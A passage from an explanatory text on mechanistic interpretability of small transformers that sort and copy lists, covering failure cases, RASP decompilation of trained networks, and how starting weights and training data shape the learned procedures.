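A statistical method for finding quantiles is a still closer relative. A *quantile* is a value with a given share τ of the data below it; the median is the quantile for τ = 0.5. One can find it without sorting the data, by choosing the x with the lowest total penalty. Each item above x adds τ per unit of distance, and each item below adds 1 − τ. The function fₖ, negated and shifted by a constant, is this penalty with τ = (k + 0.5)/n for a list of n items. In the example with 3 and 10, τ is 0.75. The penalty is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 at x = 10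 and 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 at x = 3, so 10 is chosen again, by the same margin of 3.5 as in the table. Quantile regression, the subject of *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001), uses the same idea to estimate how quantiles depend on other variables.

### A 5 that was never in the list

Qi and Zhong's third sorter writes its output one item at a time, like the first, but its lists can contain repeats. The three performed quite differently:

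| How the sorter writes | Lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time | Ten different numbers from 0 to 14 | All 3,003 sets correct |
| One item at a time | Ten numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of harder ones |
| All places at once | One to ten numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | 100% at first, then two failures found in a million further lists |

The harder lists use fewer distinct numbers, so they contain more repeats. Qi and Zhong introduced them because a sorter trained on purely random lists did badly on inputs such as five 0s and five 1s, where it switched from 0 to 1 at the wrong place.

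One of the two failures in a million was the list 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9. The network output 0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, replacing one 9 with a 5 that was not in the input. The output is in order, so a test that checked only the order would accept it.

The formula itself gets this list right. For the second place, f₁(x) is 0.5x from 0 to 9, which gives 2.5 at x = 5 and 4.5 at x = 9. This slope is shallow, and averaging makes it shallower. The seven 9s should contribute nothing to it, but the learned curves are only roughly straight, and any small error in the curve for 9 counts seven times. These errors probably added up to a bump at 5. Qi and Zhong call their analysis complete, and the argument that fₖ sorts is sound, but it applies to the formula, which the weights only approximate.

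Swaps only rearrange the items already in the list, so no sequence of swaps could have produced that 5. With bad comparisons, selection sort might have left the 0 among the 9s, but it would still have returned one 0 and seven 9s. In the network, only the scores prevent a 5 from appearing in the output. The sorter that writes one item at a time has the same weakness. Given five 1s and five 9s, it returned five 1s, an 8 and four 9s. It can also return the wrong number of copies of an item, as when it turned six 8s and four 9s into seven 8s and three 9s.

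A network that can only swap items cannot lose any of them, even before training, though it may never finish sorting the list. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers to sort six or eight items by repeatedly choosing two neighbours for a program to exchange. The network received a reward when the list was in order and a small penalty for each swap that left it unsorted. This is close to bubble sort, the textbook method that walks along a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Of the networks with embeddings longer than 16 numbers, 99.2% learned to choose a correct swap every time for six items, but only 37.4% did for eight.

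Surprisingly, the sorter with 98.6% accuracy did worse than the one that fills all places at once. Its task is, if anything, easier, because its lists always have ten items and it can attend to its own earlier outputs. Qi and Zhong suspect that it mixes the two procedures. For numbers from 0 to 4, its attention is nearly even, as in the fₖ procedure, while for 5 to 9 it resembles next-larger-value search. The search pattern appeared early in training and later partly gave way to even attention. When Qi and Zhong prevented the search by stopping the queries from depending on the last output, the loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100%. The search seems easier to start learning but harder to get right when lists contain repeats.

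### Two heads and the gaps in the training lists

By the end of training, the heads in the two-head sorters of Urdshals and Urdshals had usually split the search between them by number range. Each head copies only certain blocks of neighbouring numbers, and together the blocks cover the whole range. Bucket sort also divides the range into intervals, but it uses an exact test to put each item into one bucket and then sorts the buckets separately. In the two-head sorters, both heads score every item, the network adds their outputs, and the boundaries are learned in training.

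The division into blocks appears to be due to the *gap*, the difference between two neighbouring values in the sorted list. Suppose the last output is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15. If scores fall steadily with value, the score for 12 exceeds the score for 15 by three times the slope. If the list contained 13 instead of 15, the difference would be only one times the slope, so lists with small gaps need steep slopes. Scores can fall more steeply across a block of ten numbers than across 50 without becoming enormous.

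Urdshals and Urdshals tested this by varying the average gap in the training lists over a roughly tenfold range. The slope multiplied by the average gap hardly changed. When the slope is divided by the average size of the table entries, a line fitted to the results puts this product at 0.48 for an average gap of 2 and 0.54 for a gap of 18. Training seems to make the slope steep enough for the usual gaps and then largely stops steepening it, since a steeper slope would barely reduce the loss.

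The network is much less reliable on gaps that rarely occur in training. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the query-key tables into regions and measured the loss in each. The three most common regions each covered 27% to 30% of the training cases, and their losses correspond to giving the right answer a probability of about 96% or 97%. Three regions for large jumps each covered less than half a percent, and there the probability was only 54% to 74%. In one of these rare regions, and in another that never occurred in training, the scores on average rise with value instead of falling, so the network has the order backwards. A comparison sort applies the same "less than" to every pair, so its accuracy doesn't vary with the size of the gap.

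Training on lists with smaller and more even gaps, averaging 2.2 instead of the usual 4.7, led to another arrangement. One head copied the entire range. The other attended to the same items but had a negative diagonal in its output-value table, so attending to a number through that head made the model less likely to output it. Researchers had earlier found such *copy-suppressing* heads in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI.

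Textbook sorts have no step that counts against the item just found, as this head does. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the head's output with its average over the dataset, accuracy stayed the same, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less certain. The sorting therefore works without the head, which makes small adjustments to the probabilities. In GPT-2, such heads seem to curb overconfidence. Here the head makes the network more confident, which lowers the loss because the network is always right.

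The procedure a model learns depends on the spread of the gaps as well as their average, whereas a programmer would use the same selection sort regardless. In one series of experiments, the average gap was close to 5, the smallest allowed gap was 2, and the largest varied. When the largest was 11 or less, one head usually shrank to almost nothing and the other did all the sorting. When it was between 12 and 19, the weaker head became copy-suppressing, and when it was 21 or more, the two heads split the range between them.

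### The procedures side by side

| Procedure | Operation | Memory | Exactness | Dependence on the value range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | Compares two items at a time, then swaps | The list itself, with the sorted part in front | Exact, however close the values | None; needs only a "less than" for the items |
| Next-larger-value search | Scores every item against the last output and copies the favourite | The last output | Approximate; weakest for close values and for gaps rare in training | Needs learned scores for every pair of numbers |
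| Counting sort | Adds one to the tally for each item's value | One counter per possible value | Exact | Needs a known range; time and space grow with it |
| fₖ procedure | Adds one curve per item and picks the highest point | None; computes each place separately | Approximate; the lead over neighbouring values shrinks as the list grows | Needs a learned curve for every number |

The two learned rows are less certain than the textbook ones because they are hypotheses about what thousands of weights do together, whereas selection sort is defined by its code. Much of the evidence for these hypotheses consists of patterns that researchers recognized in pictures. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview, warns against treating attention weights as explanations, since they do not always correspond to what a model does.

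Urdshals and Urdshals say they expect that more is going on in their models than they describe, and they judged by eye whether a model's heads divided the range or suppressed copying. The relative size of the weaker head's weights, which they did not consult while labelling, separates the types cleanly, which supports their labels. However, they tried only three random starting points for the basic model, and the number of blocks differed by up to one. They also did not alter the slopes in a trained model to see whether it then sorts a different range of gaps best, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

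Bhalla and colleagues describe the swapping networks with two rules: attention scores put the items in order, and the network swaps the neighbours whose scores differ most. In the accurate networks for six items, with large enough embeddings, the scores ordered about 87% of pairs correctly, or all but about two of the fifteen. The second rule predicted 76% of the swaps. Yet nearly all of these networks made a correct swap every time, so for about a quarter of their swaps they must have used something that the two rules do not capture.

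## Programs extracted automatically from trained models

Researchers found the sorting procedures described so far by studying a network's tables and recognizing a pattern in them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues, describes a method that automates much of this work. It turns a trained transformer into a short program in a dialect of RASP, the reverse of what the Tracr compiler does. Researchers can then run the program and the network on the same lists and count how often they agree.

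Other researchers make extraction easier by training unusual networks. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) design a transformer whose internal choices become discrete during training, like the steps of a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead start from small, standard GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way.

### Rewriting the network, then deleting most of it

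The first stage translates the whole network. The vector at each position is a sum of contributions from the token, its position, the attention heads and the MLPs, and each contribution becomes a named variable. Where possible, a variable holds one number per vocabulary token, which is much easier to read than a few hundred numbers with no obvious meaning. After an attention step, for example, it might hold 0.77 for the token 9 and 0.23 for the token 10.

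A network with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines. Four *select* lines score the combinations of token and position (token against token, token against position and so on). Two *aggregate* lines collect tokens and positions according to those scores, using softmax, and one line computes the MLP's output. Five *project* lines convert the results into output scores, and the last line adds these up and makes the prediction. Deeper networks produce far longer programs, because every route through the layers gets its own variable. With four layers of four heads each, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

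The translation is exact only under an assumption about layer normalization, which rescales each vector before the network uses it. Layer normalization divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so the size of each contribution depends on all the others, and the program cannot treat them separately. The method therefore replaces the spread with the same constant for every input. The *linear layer norm assumption* is that this replacement barely changes the network's answers, which holds for only some trained networks.

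The second stage deletes lines. Every connection gets an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the connection's value with a constant, so it carries no information about the current list. An optimizer closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output probabilities close to the original ones. The researchers repeat this with different penalties on program size and keep the shortest program whose most probable token matches the network's at every output position on at least 90% of test inputs. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the program shrank from 16 million lines to three.

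Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining learned tables with simple ones from a library, such as a table that picks the position just before the current one. This worked for 34% of the select steps and 19% of the MLP steps in the published programs. The method simplifies the other tables by pushing their entries towards zero and rounding them, and a person has to interpret these tables.

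### The sorting program

The sorter has one layer with one head and an MLP. It sorts lists of different numbers from 0 to 150, and it trained on inputs of length up to 50. The extracted program has five lines. Here is what they do for the list 10, 15, 4, 9 when the last output was 4:

| Line | Step | Result after 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select: look up a score for each token, given the last output | 9 scores highest |
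| 2 | Aggregate: turn the scores into weights and collect the tokens | A weighted histogram, mostly 9 |
| 3 | Per-position step: sharpen the histogram | Almost only 9 |
| 4 | Project: give each token an output score according to its amount | 9 has the highest score |
| 5 | Softmax: convert the scores to probabilities | The prediction is 9 |

Line 1 is again the search for the next larger value. At SEP, where there is no previous output, the smallest number in the list gets the most weight.

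Line 3 is new, because the sorters in the previous section had no MLP to sharpen the result of attention. In one of the sample inputs that the researchers inspected, the histogram held 63% of one number, 21% of another and 9% of a third, and the sharpened output strongly favoured the first. The right item therefore needs only the largest share of the attention, not nearly all of it. If a wrong item had the largest share, though, the same step would increase the network's confidence in that item.

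Line 3 also ends the list. After 15 there is no larger number, so the scores are nearly equal and the histogram is spread over many tokens. The MLP turns a histogram like that into an end marker. Selection sort stops when it has filled every place, but this program does not count places, so if it skipped the 9, it would stop one item short.

The five lines leave out a lot of detail. The table in line 1 has an entry for each of 22,801 pairs of numbers, and no table in the library could replace it. The library's sharpening step did not reproduce line 3 well enough either, so "sharpen" is the researchers' description of what they saw in samples. A textbook sort does all of this with a single "less than" sign.

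The network sorted 97.8% of inputs correctly within the training length and 100% in both longer ranges, up to length 150. It may have done better on long lists because all the lists draw on the same 151 numbers, so long lists have few large gaps, which were hardest for the sorters of Urdshals and Urdshals.

### What agreement on nine lists in ten means

The program sorted 95% of test lists correctly after pruning and 90% after the last simplification, and its agreement with the network also fell from 95% to 90%. Since the network makes few mistakes, most of the program's errors must be on lists that the network sorts correctly. The program has lost part of what the network does on those lists, perhaps because rounding the table in line 1 removed small differences between the scores of close values.

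The program describes a single step well. If mistakes were independent, getting 90% of 50-item lists entirely right would take about 99.8% accuracy on each item. But a textbook program that failed on one list in ten would be wrong. Two programs are normally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, whereas here a program counts as "equivalent" if it agrees with the network on at least nine random lists in ten. The last simplification can take a program below that threshold. In a task that asks for the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings, it reduced agreement with one network from 92% to 80%.

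An extracted program can be right on every random test and still contain errors. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied networks restricted so that their computation can be written out as Python code. One extracted program, which labels each number in a list with how often it occurs, was right on every sampled test list but answered six when given seven copies of 4. The code showed that it had counted the 4s correctly but could not output seven, because no training example had needed that answer.

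Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs, and it failed on 42, or about one in 8,000. A random test could easily miss errors that rare. When they retrained with more examples of high counts, five new networks got every input right. They could test every input because the lists had at most seven items, drawn from six symbols. The sorter can't be checked this way because there are far too many lists of numbers from 0 to 150.

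### The copying program

The program for copying lists without repeats comes from a network with two layers, each with one head. Simple tables from the library could replace all of its learned tables, so the whole procedure can be described in a few sentences.

The first head attends to the position just before each token and tags the token with the one before it. In 10, 15, 4, 9, the 15 gets the tag 10 and the 4 gets the tag 15. The second head attends to the token whose tag equals the last token written, and the network outputs that tagged token. At SEP, the second head attends to the token tagged with the start marker, which is the first item. If the second head attends to SEP, no number gets any support, and a small constant bias toward the end marker makes the network output it.

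| Last token | Token with that tag | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | 10, tagged with the start marker | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | SEP | End marker |

This is *content lookup*, which means copying by finding where the recent text occurred before and outputting what followed it. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and called it an induction head.

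The extracted program keeps its place in the list only by the last item it wrote, whereas an index loop uses a counter. The closest textbook structure is probably the linked list, which stores each item with a pointer to the next.

A mistake therefore affects the two methods differently. If an index loop wrote the wrong third item, it would still copy the fourth correctly. If the extracted program wrote 9 after 15, it would next look for the token tagged 9, find SEP and stop, leaving 4 out of the copy. Content lookup also requires distinct items, because a list with two 4s has two tokens tagged 4.

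A transformer has good reason to learn the lookup because the first head only needs to look one position back, whatever the list's length. An index loop built from attention would need a different offset for every length, since in this format the next item to copy from a list of n items is n positions back. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* leaves general arithmetic on positions out of its restricted version of RASP for a similar reason. Position vectors that support such arithmetic at length 20 may not support it at length 50.

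The final program is an idealized version of the network. Its library tables are multiplied by 10,000, which makes the score margin so large that attention goes almost entirely to the right item, however long the list. With these tables, the program copied 100% of lists correctly, up from 93%. Its agreement with the network was only 94%, which is odd because the network itself copied at least 99% of lists correctly in every length range.

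### Copying pairs and copying backwards

Content lookup can handle some repeats if it uses more context. In one task, items may recur but no pair of neighbours does, as in 3, 5, 3, 8. After the network writes 3, 5, 3, matching the last output alone leaves both 5 and 8 as candidates, since both follow a 3 in the input. One extracted program tags each token with the two tokens before it. It then adds two scores, one for a match with the last output and one for a match with the output before that. Only the 8 follows 5, 3, so only the 8 gets both scores. The finished network does the same matching less simply, with an MLP that combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable.

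A network trained to copy a list backwards tags each input item with the token before it. To choose the next output, it finds the earlier occurrence of the last output and writes that item's tag. For 10, 15, 4, 9, it should write 9, 4, 15, 10. After it writes 9 and 4, the sequence contains two 4s, the original after 15 and the new one after 9. If the new 4 were also tagged with the token before it, its tag would be 9. The network avoids this by giving every token after SEP the tag SEP, so only the original 4 has a number as its tag.

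### Networks that yielded no program

The researchers tried eleven algorithmic tasks. On eight, at least one network stayed accurate on inputs longer than those in training (*length generalization*), and the method extracted a program. The other three were addition, copying lists with repeats, and parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of 1s. No network generalized on these three, and the method extracted nothing.

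The same pattern appeared within tasks. A larger network trained to copy lists without repeats made no errors up to length 50, but it correctly copied only 8.3% of lists between 51 and 100 and none beyond that. The method extracted no program from this network. Across all 31 networks and training snapshots listed for the algorithmic tasks, the method worked on exactly those that were at least 90% accurate at lengths 101 to 150.

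Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think the other networks probably contain no short program to extract. They accept that the method could miss one, for example if the layer-norm assumption fails, but they think this is uncommon. In support of their view, most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections when the researchers pruned them with the original layer normalization in place, so the assumption cannot be the only obstacle.

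Two of the three failed tasks are weak evidence, though, because the networks had not learned them properly. Within the training length, the addition network was right only 50% of the time and the parity network 93.9%. Only the network for copying with repeats learned its task at the training lengths and then failed on longer lists.

Theory supports a link between short programs and length generalization. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that if a single solution of a restricted kind works at every length, an idealized form of training eventually produces networks that are correct on inputs twice as long as those in training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The networks generalized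 reliably when the language had a program in a related dialect, and their accuracy collapsed when it had none.

These results are about tasks, however, and a network could contain a short program that works only up to length 50. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues looked for such programs in six networks that were nearly perfect within the training length and poor beyond it. When they required the program to match the network only up to length 50, the method succeeded on three of the six. For those three, the method had failed earlier because the program also had to reproduce the network's errors on longer inputs. The method still found no program for the other three, which fits the view that some networks get the right answers through a tangled computation.

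The researchers' own tests on formal languages provide the strongest evidence that the method can miss a program. It extracted programs from only nine of the fourteen networks that generalized. One of the five failures was a network for brackets nested at most three deep, which was 100% accurate at every length tested. The method extracted similar bracket-counting programs for depths of two, four and twelve, so the network for depth three probably has a comparable one. Extraction failed at the layer-norm step, and the most likely explanation is that this network also counts brackets but relies on the varying scale that the method removes.

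Whether a task has a short program also depends on the programming language. The three tasks that failed here were copying with repeats, parity and addition. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for all three in a version of restricted RASP that can repeat a step as many times as the input requires. The index loop is short because it can repeat steps in the same way, but an ordinary transformer cannot do this within a forward pass.

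## How the learned procedure changes from one training run to another

Selection sort is the same program every time it runs, but the procedure a network learns for sorting depends on its design, its training examples and the random values its weights started from. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reports that ten networks trained on the same task from different starting weights differed in whether they could handle longer inputs and whether the paper's method could extract a program from them.

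Gatmiry and colleagues found that a network's starting weights can determine which of two sorting procedures it learns. Their networks have two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, and no position vectors. Most trained on lists of 16 different integers between 1 and some maximum N, often 256. Each training step used 4,096 new lists, and training continued for 60,000 steps, long after the networks reached 100% accuracy. The training lists came in the same order in every run, so only the starting weights differed.

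The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each finished network. Some networks sorted as well as before, and the others got almost no list right. Removing the first attention layer ruined all of them. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that still sort without the second attention layer *single-stage* and those that need it *two-stage*.

The near-zero score is for whole lists, which exaggerates the difference. A network that got each item right half the time would get all 16 right in only about one list in 65,000. So a two-stage network can still do much of its sorting in the first layer.

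Two-stage and single-stage networks are both perfectly accurate at the training length, so an accuracy test at that length would not distinguish them. On longer random lists, only the two-stage networks stay almost perfect.

### Longer lists have smaller gaps

The explanation starts with the gap between neighbouring values in the sorted list. K different numbers from 1 to N divide the range from 0 to N + 1 into K + 1 gaps, which all have the same average size. The mean gap is therefore (N + 1)/(K + 1). The share of gaps that are exactly 1 works out as K/N. For N = 256:

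| List length | Mean gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 12.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A longer list thus also has its values packed closer together, which single-stage networks handle badly even at the training length. Among networks trained on lists of 32, the single-stage ones got 89% of the items right on a run of 32 consecutive integers. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of such lists would come out entirely right. The two-stage networks made no errors, although the probability that a random training list is such a run is about 10⁻³⁹, so they must have learned something more general than the lists they trained on.

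The networks also fail on large gaps between values. Gatmiry and colleagues built lists with an empty stretch between two neighbouring values and tested only the step across it. Every network was accurate for gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. The limit was typically higher for two-stage networks, but for both types it shrank as the training lists got longer. Training on lists of 64 made even the single-stage networks reliable on consecutive integers, but it also caused more failures on large gaps. The two-stage networks are therefore accurate on long random lists, where large gaps are rare, but not on all long lists. Selection sort has no such limits because its comparisons are exact at any gap.

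### How two layers share the work

A single-stage network spreads its attention over several numbers just above the last output, and its later parts apparently pick the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the positions that got more than 4% of the attention, which they call the candidate set:

| | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, training length | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| First layer, eight times that length | 8.7 | 3.1 |

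The second layer of the two-stage networks also had about 1.5 candidates at the training length, rising to about 6 at sixteen times that length.

In a two-stage network, the first attention layer's output affects the prediction by two routes. It goes directly into the vector from which the network makes its prediction, and it changes the query that the second attention layer uses. To measure the direct route, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a number they chose, but let only the direct route carry the change. In a separate test, they forced the second layer's attention. They then counted how often the network wrote the chosen number.

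When the gap to the correct next item was 1, results varied widely among the 23 two-stage networks tested, and either intervention worked on its own in about 20% of cases. The direct route had much less influence at a gap of 10 and almost none at 20, while forcing the second layer worked nearly every time. The first layer therefore helps handle small gaps, while the second layer handles large ones.

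At gaps in between, the first layer seems to narrow the second layer's search. If the first layer attends to only one number from each position, the second layer's attention score depends on four numbers:

score = q(z, x) · k(t, y)

Here z is the last output and t is the list item that the head is scoring. The first layer attended to the number x from the position of z, and to the number y from the position of t. Changing y made almost no difference to the scores. The items with high scores were roughly between z and x, and changing x moved that range, so x acts as an upper bound on the search.

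For example, the researchers set the last output to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to larger and larger numbers. The number the second layer favoured also rose, usually staying between 250 and the forced number, until it levelled off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention evenly among up to four numbers, the favoured number followed the smallest of them. This suits sorting, because the next item is the smallest number above the last output.

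With an upper bound, the second layer only needs to order items correctly within a small window, not across the whole vocabulary. At average gaps, its top choice was correct about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer.

This hint probably doesn't explain the networks' accuracy on the longest lists, though, because it fails when x is very close to z, and the longest lists consist of very small gaps. At a gap of 1, most two-stage networks predicted every item correctly even without the second attention layer. The second layer may help mainly by handling the large gaps, so that the first can specialize in small ones. A correlation supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Among two-stage networks trained on lists of only four items, those whose first layer attended more to the input list at a gap of 1 were more accurate at length 256 (correlation 0.77).

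The specialization also varies with the size of the numbers, whereas a textbook comparison doesn't become more accurate as numbers grow. At a gap of 1, the first layer's accuracy was near chance when the last output was a small number, rose steeply around 150 and was close to perfect above 250.

### Steering the outcome

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose the type in advance by changing the starting scale, the typical size of a layer's random starting weights. They trained 100 networks for each setting, here with N = 128:

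| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Changing the starting weights by 20% or 30% is enough to determine which procedure the network learns. This is probably because a layer with larger starting weights receives larger corrections early in training and develops sooner. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, little error remains to train the second. In single-stage networks, the second layer almost never attends to the number that the network then outputs, which is consistent with this explanation.

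The difficulty of the task also affects which procedure a network learns. Nearly all networks were single-stage with N = 64, and most were two-stage with N = 512. Longer embeddings made two-stage networks less common. At N = 256, every network with embeddings of 32 numbers was two-stage, and none with embeddings of 80 numbers was. Networks seem to learn to use the second layer when the task is hard to do with the first layer alone.

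An older experiment by Li and McClelland (2022), *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, fits this pattern. It trained transformers to sort items by shape, then colour, then texture. On lists longer than those in training, one-layer networks got 76% of item features right with one head and 91% with two, while two-layer networks got 99.6%. Two-layer networks with different starting weights divided the work in the same way. The first layer attended to unsorted items with the same shape as the last output, and the second attended to the next item. Chance may therefore have less influence when a task needs both layers, though the experiment used only four random starts per design.

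Extra training tasks can also change the learned procedure. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of up to 20 numbers, with repeats allowed. At the separator, these networks find the smallest number. At each later position, the second attention layer brings up both the current number and its successor, and the MLP then removes the current one.

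With ordinary training, accuracy on lists of 100 items stayed below 1%. Alternating between sorting and a task that requires only the successor of a given list item raised accuracy to 52.4%. Including more repeats in the training lists raised it further, to 92.6%, but had no effect without the successor task.

Awasthi and Gupta also tried a counting task, in which the network had to identify which of two numbers appeared less often. This made length generalization worse than having no extra task, even though counting seems just as relevant to lists with repeats. They suspect that an extra task helps when it matches the procedure the network already tends to learn.

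### Where the pattern breaks

Networks with more layers also learn different procedures in different training runs. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 four-layer networks with equal starting scales, and each needed two, three or all four of its attention layers, although one is enough for the task. When the later layers started with smaller weights, 14 of the 50 networks used only the first layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists and the others succeeded, as happened with two-layer networks. However, the division by gap size did not clearly carry over to the deeper networks, and their candidate sets did not shrink from layer to layer.

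A second head per layer changes the result more. In one set of two-layer, two-head networks, all were single-stage, yet all generalized to longer lists. Networks with one layer and two heads also generalized, while those with one layer and one head did not. The failure therefore occurs only when one head does all the searching. The one-layer, two-head networks also show that a network can generalize without a hint passed from layer to layer, since their two heads run in parallel and neither can use the other's result.

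Both heads were necessary in the one-layer networks, even when either head was large enough to sort alone. The heads may divide the numbers between them, like those in the two-head sorters of Urdshals and Urdshals, but Gatmiry and colleagues did not determine what each head does.

To train networks to find the minimum, the researchers drew 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed, and again got both types of network. The pattern reversed, with the single-stage networks doing better on longer lists. The two-stage networks fail when many values lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. The single-stage networks have more trouble with repeated values, perhaps because every extra copy of a rival value raises the score margin that the minimum needs. Repeats also become more common in longer lists, but slowly. A list of 128 random numbers from this range contains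 only about two equal pairs on average, and these are seldom near the minimum.

Selection sort's inner loop finds the minimum, so a programmer who has a correct selection sort also has a correct minimum finder. But in the networks, the arrangement that helps with one of these tasks hurts with the other. A third task, paying an amount by repeatedly using the largest coin that fits, showed the same pattern as sorting, but less clearly.

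### Networks that may only swap

If starting weights can change the procedure a network learns, a designer might try to keep the procedure the same across runs by restricting the network to the moves of a textbook algorithm. The swapping networks of Bhalla and colleagues are a good test of this approach because they can only swap neighbouring items and learned from rewards alone, without being shown which swap to make.

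This format guarantees that the items are preserved, but it also limits speed. A random list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and on average half of them are in the wrong order. Swapping two neighbours corrects at most one pair, so sorting takes at least n(n − 1)/4 swaps on average, which is 7.5 for six items and 14 for eight. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) uses this argument to show that the number of swaps must grow with n², while a different set of allowed instructions lets a network sort in about n log n steps.

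The format allows different first swaps. In 2, 1, 6, 3, 4, 5, bubble sort starts at the left and swaps 2 and 1, while a rule that picks the largest drop between neighbours starts with 6 and 3. Both methods take four swaps and receive the same reward. The accurate networks tended to favour the largest drop, as measured by their attention scores, and over 90% of their swaps were at one of the two largest differences.

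How closely a network followed this rule depended on its size. For six items, accuracy stopped improving once embeddings had about 6 dimensions, but the attention scores kept getting closer to the true order until about 30 dimensions. Networks with the same perfect accuracy followed the rule to different degrees. In the eight-item networks that never became accurate, the scores put only 57% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

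A perfect score is stronger evidence here than in most tests, because Bhalla and colleagues checked every possible order, 720 for six items and 40,320 for eight. But each network sorted lists of only one length, always containing the same numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle longer lists or unusual gaps between numbers.

### Networks trained on textbook steps

Another approach is to train a network on records of the algorithm's steps. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), an early example, used records of bubble sort. To sort 9, 2, 5, the network issued commands to move pointers along the list, compare two neighbours and swap them.

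Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, trained a transformer on the stages of selection sort. At each stage, the network received the unsorted list, the sorted part so far and the number to add next. This is hardly different from ordinary training on sorted lists, where the network also predicts each item from the list and the items already written. The stages show what selection sort produces but not how it finds the next item.

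The training lists had up to eight numbers from 0 to 255. An ordinary transformer got 93% of the numbers right at length 8 and under 10% at length 100. It confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and its attention blurred after about the eighth output, so it often repeated the same number. Representing the numbers in binary and changing the attention calculation raised accuracy at length 8 to 99%, but accuracy still collapsed on longer lists.

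Yan and colleagues succeeded by adopting one more part of selection sort. They had the network output a pointer to the item it had just used, and a small learned component masked that item in the next round. With this change, a network trained on lists of up to eight items made no errors on the test lists of 100.

Masking shortens the list as sorting proceeds, but this is only part of the explanation, because the first round still includes all 100 items. Yan and colleagues point out that the network no longer has to determine which items it has already used, so it can learn larger scores and keep its attention sharp. Its task also changes from finding the next number after the last output to finding the smallest number left, as in selection sort. There is still no proof that the network preserves the items, because it generates each number instead of moving it.

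Training a network on a more detailed record of an algorithm's steps does not guarantee that it follows them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a standard graph network, in which every list item exchanges information with every other at each step. The network was trained to predict the intermediate states of insertion sort as well as the final order. Over 1,000 training steps, the error on the final order fell quickly, while the error on the intermediate states barely moved.

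The researchers then read out the network's answer before it had finished. For 32 of 64 test lists, each with 16 items, the answer was already in order after step 4. Insertion sort did not finish any of them before step 14. The network had evidently found a quicker method. Because every item was connected to every other, it could in principle use something like rank sort, but the early answers do not show which method it used.

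Mylonas and Spyropoulos got a network to follow insertion sort by building much of the algorithm into it. They connected each position only to its neighbours, supplied the result of every comparison, and rounded the role of each position to one of six labels after every step. After training on lists of 16 items, the network sorted every test list of 64 or 128 items. It still needed a separate training signal for whether the current insertion had finished, and without that signal it sorted no lists, even of 16 items.

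Step-by-step algorithms may be hard to learn in general. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) propose in *Mind The Gap* that training is best at finding procedures that do many things at once in a few steps. They found that graph networks learned breadth-first search, which explores a network in all directions at once, more easily than depth-first search, which follows one path at a time. This held even when the recorded steps were equally long and complex. Insertion sort would then be one of the harder algorithms to learn, because it handles one item at a time.

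Transformers can also write out steps and then not follow them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on mazes together with the steps of A*, a textbook method for finding the shortest path. The networks often produced a correct path after steps that broke the rules of A*. Networks trained with steps from the wrong mazes solved about as many mazes as those trained with the right steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

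That result does not always hold. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments with school mathematics in which networks trained on the correct steps did far better than networks trained on swapped or heavily shuffled steps when problems needed longer reasoning. The shuffled steps were still useful, even though they never formed a valid solution.

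## Tests of copying and sorting, from small models to deployed language models

Researchers can inspect the weights of a small network, but the weights of many deployed language models are private, so they have to infer the procedure from the model's mistakes. Copying is useful here because repeated items should cause errors in a procedure that looks items up by content, but not in one that steps through the list by index.

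### Repeating a few letters on purpose

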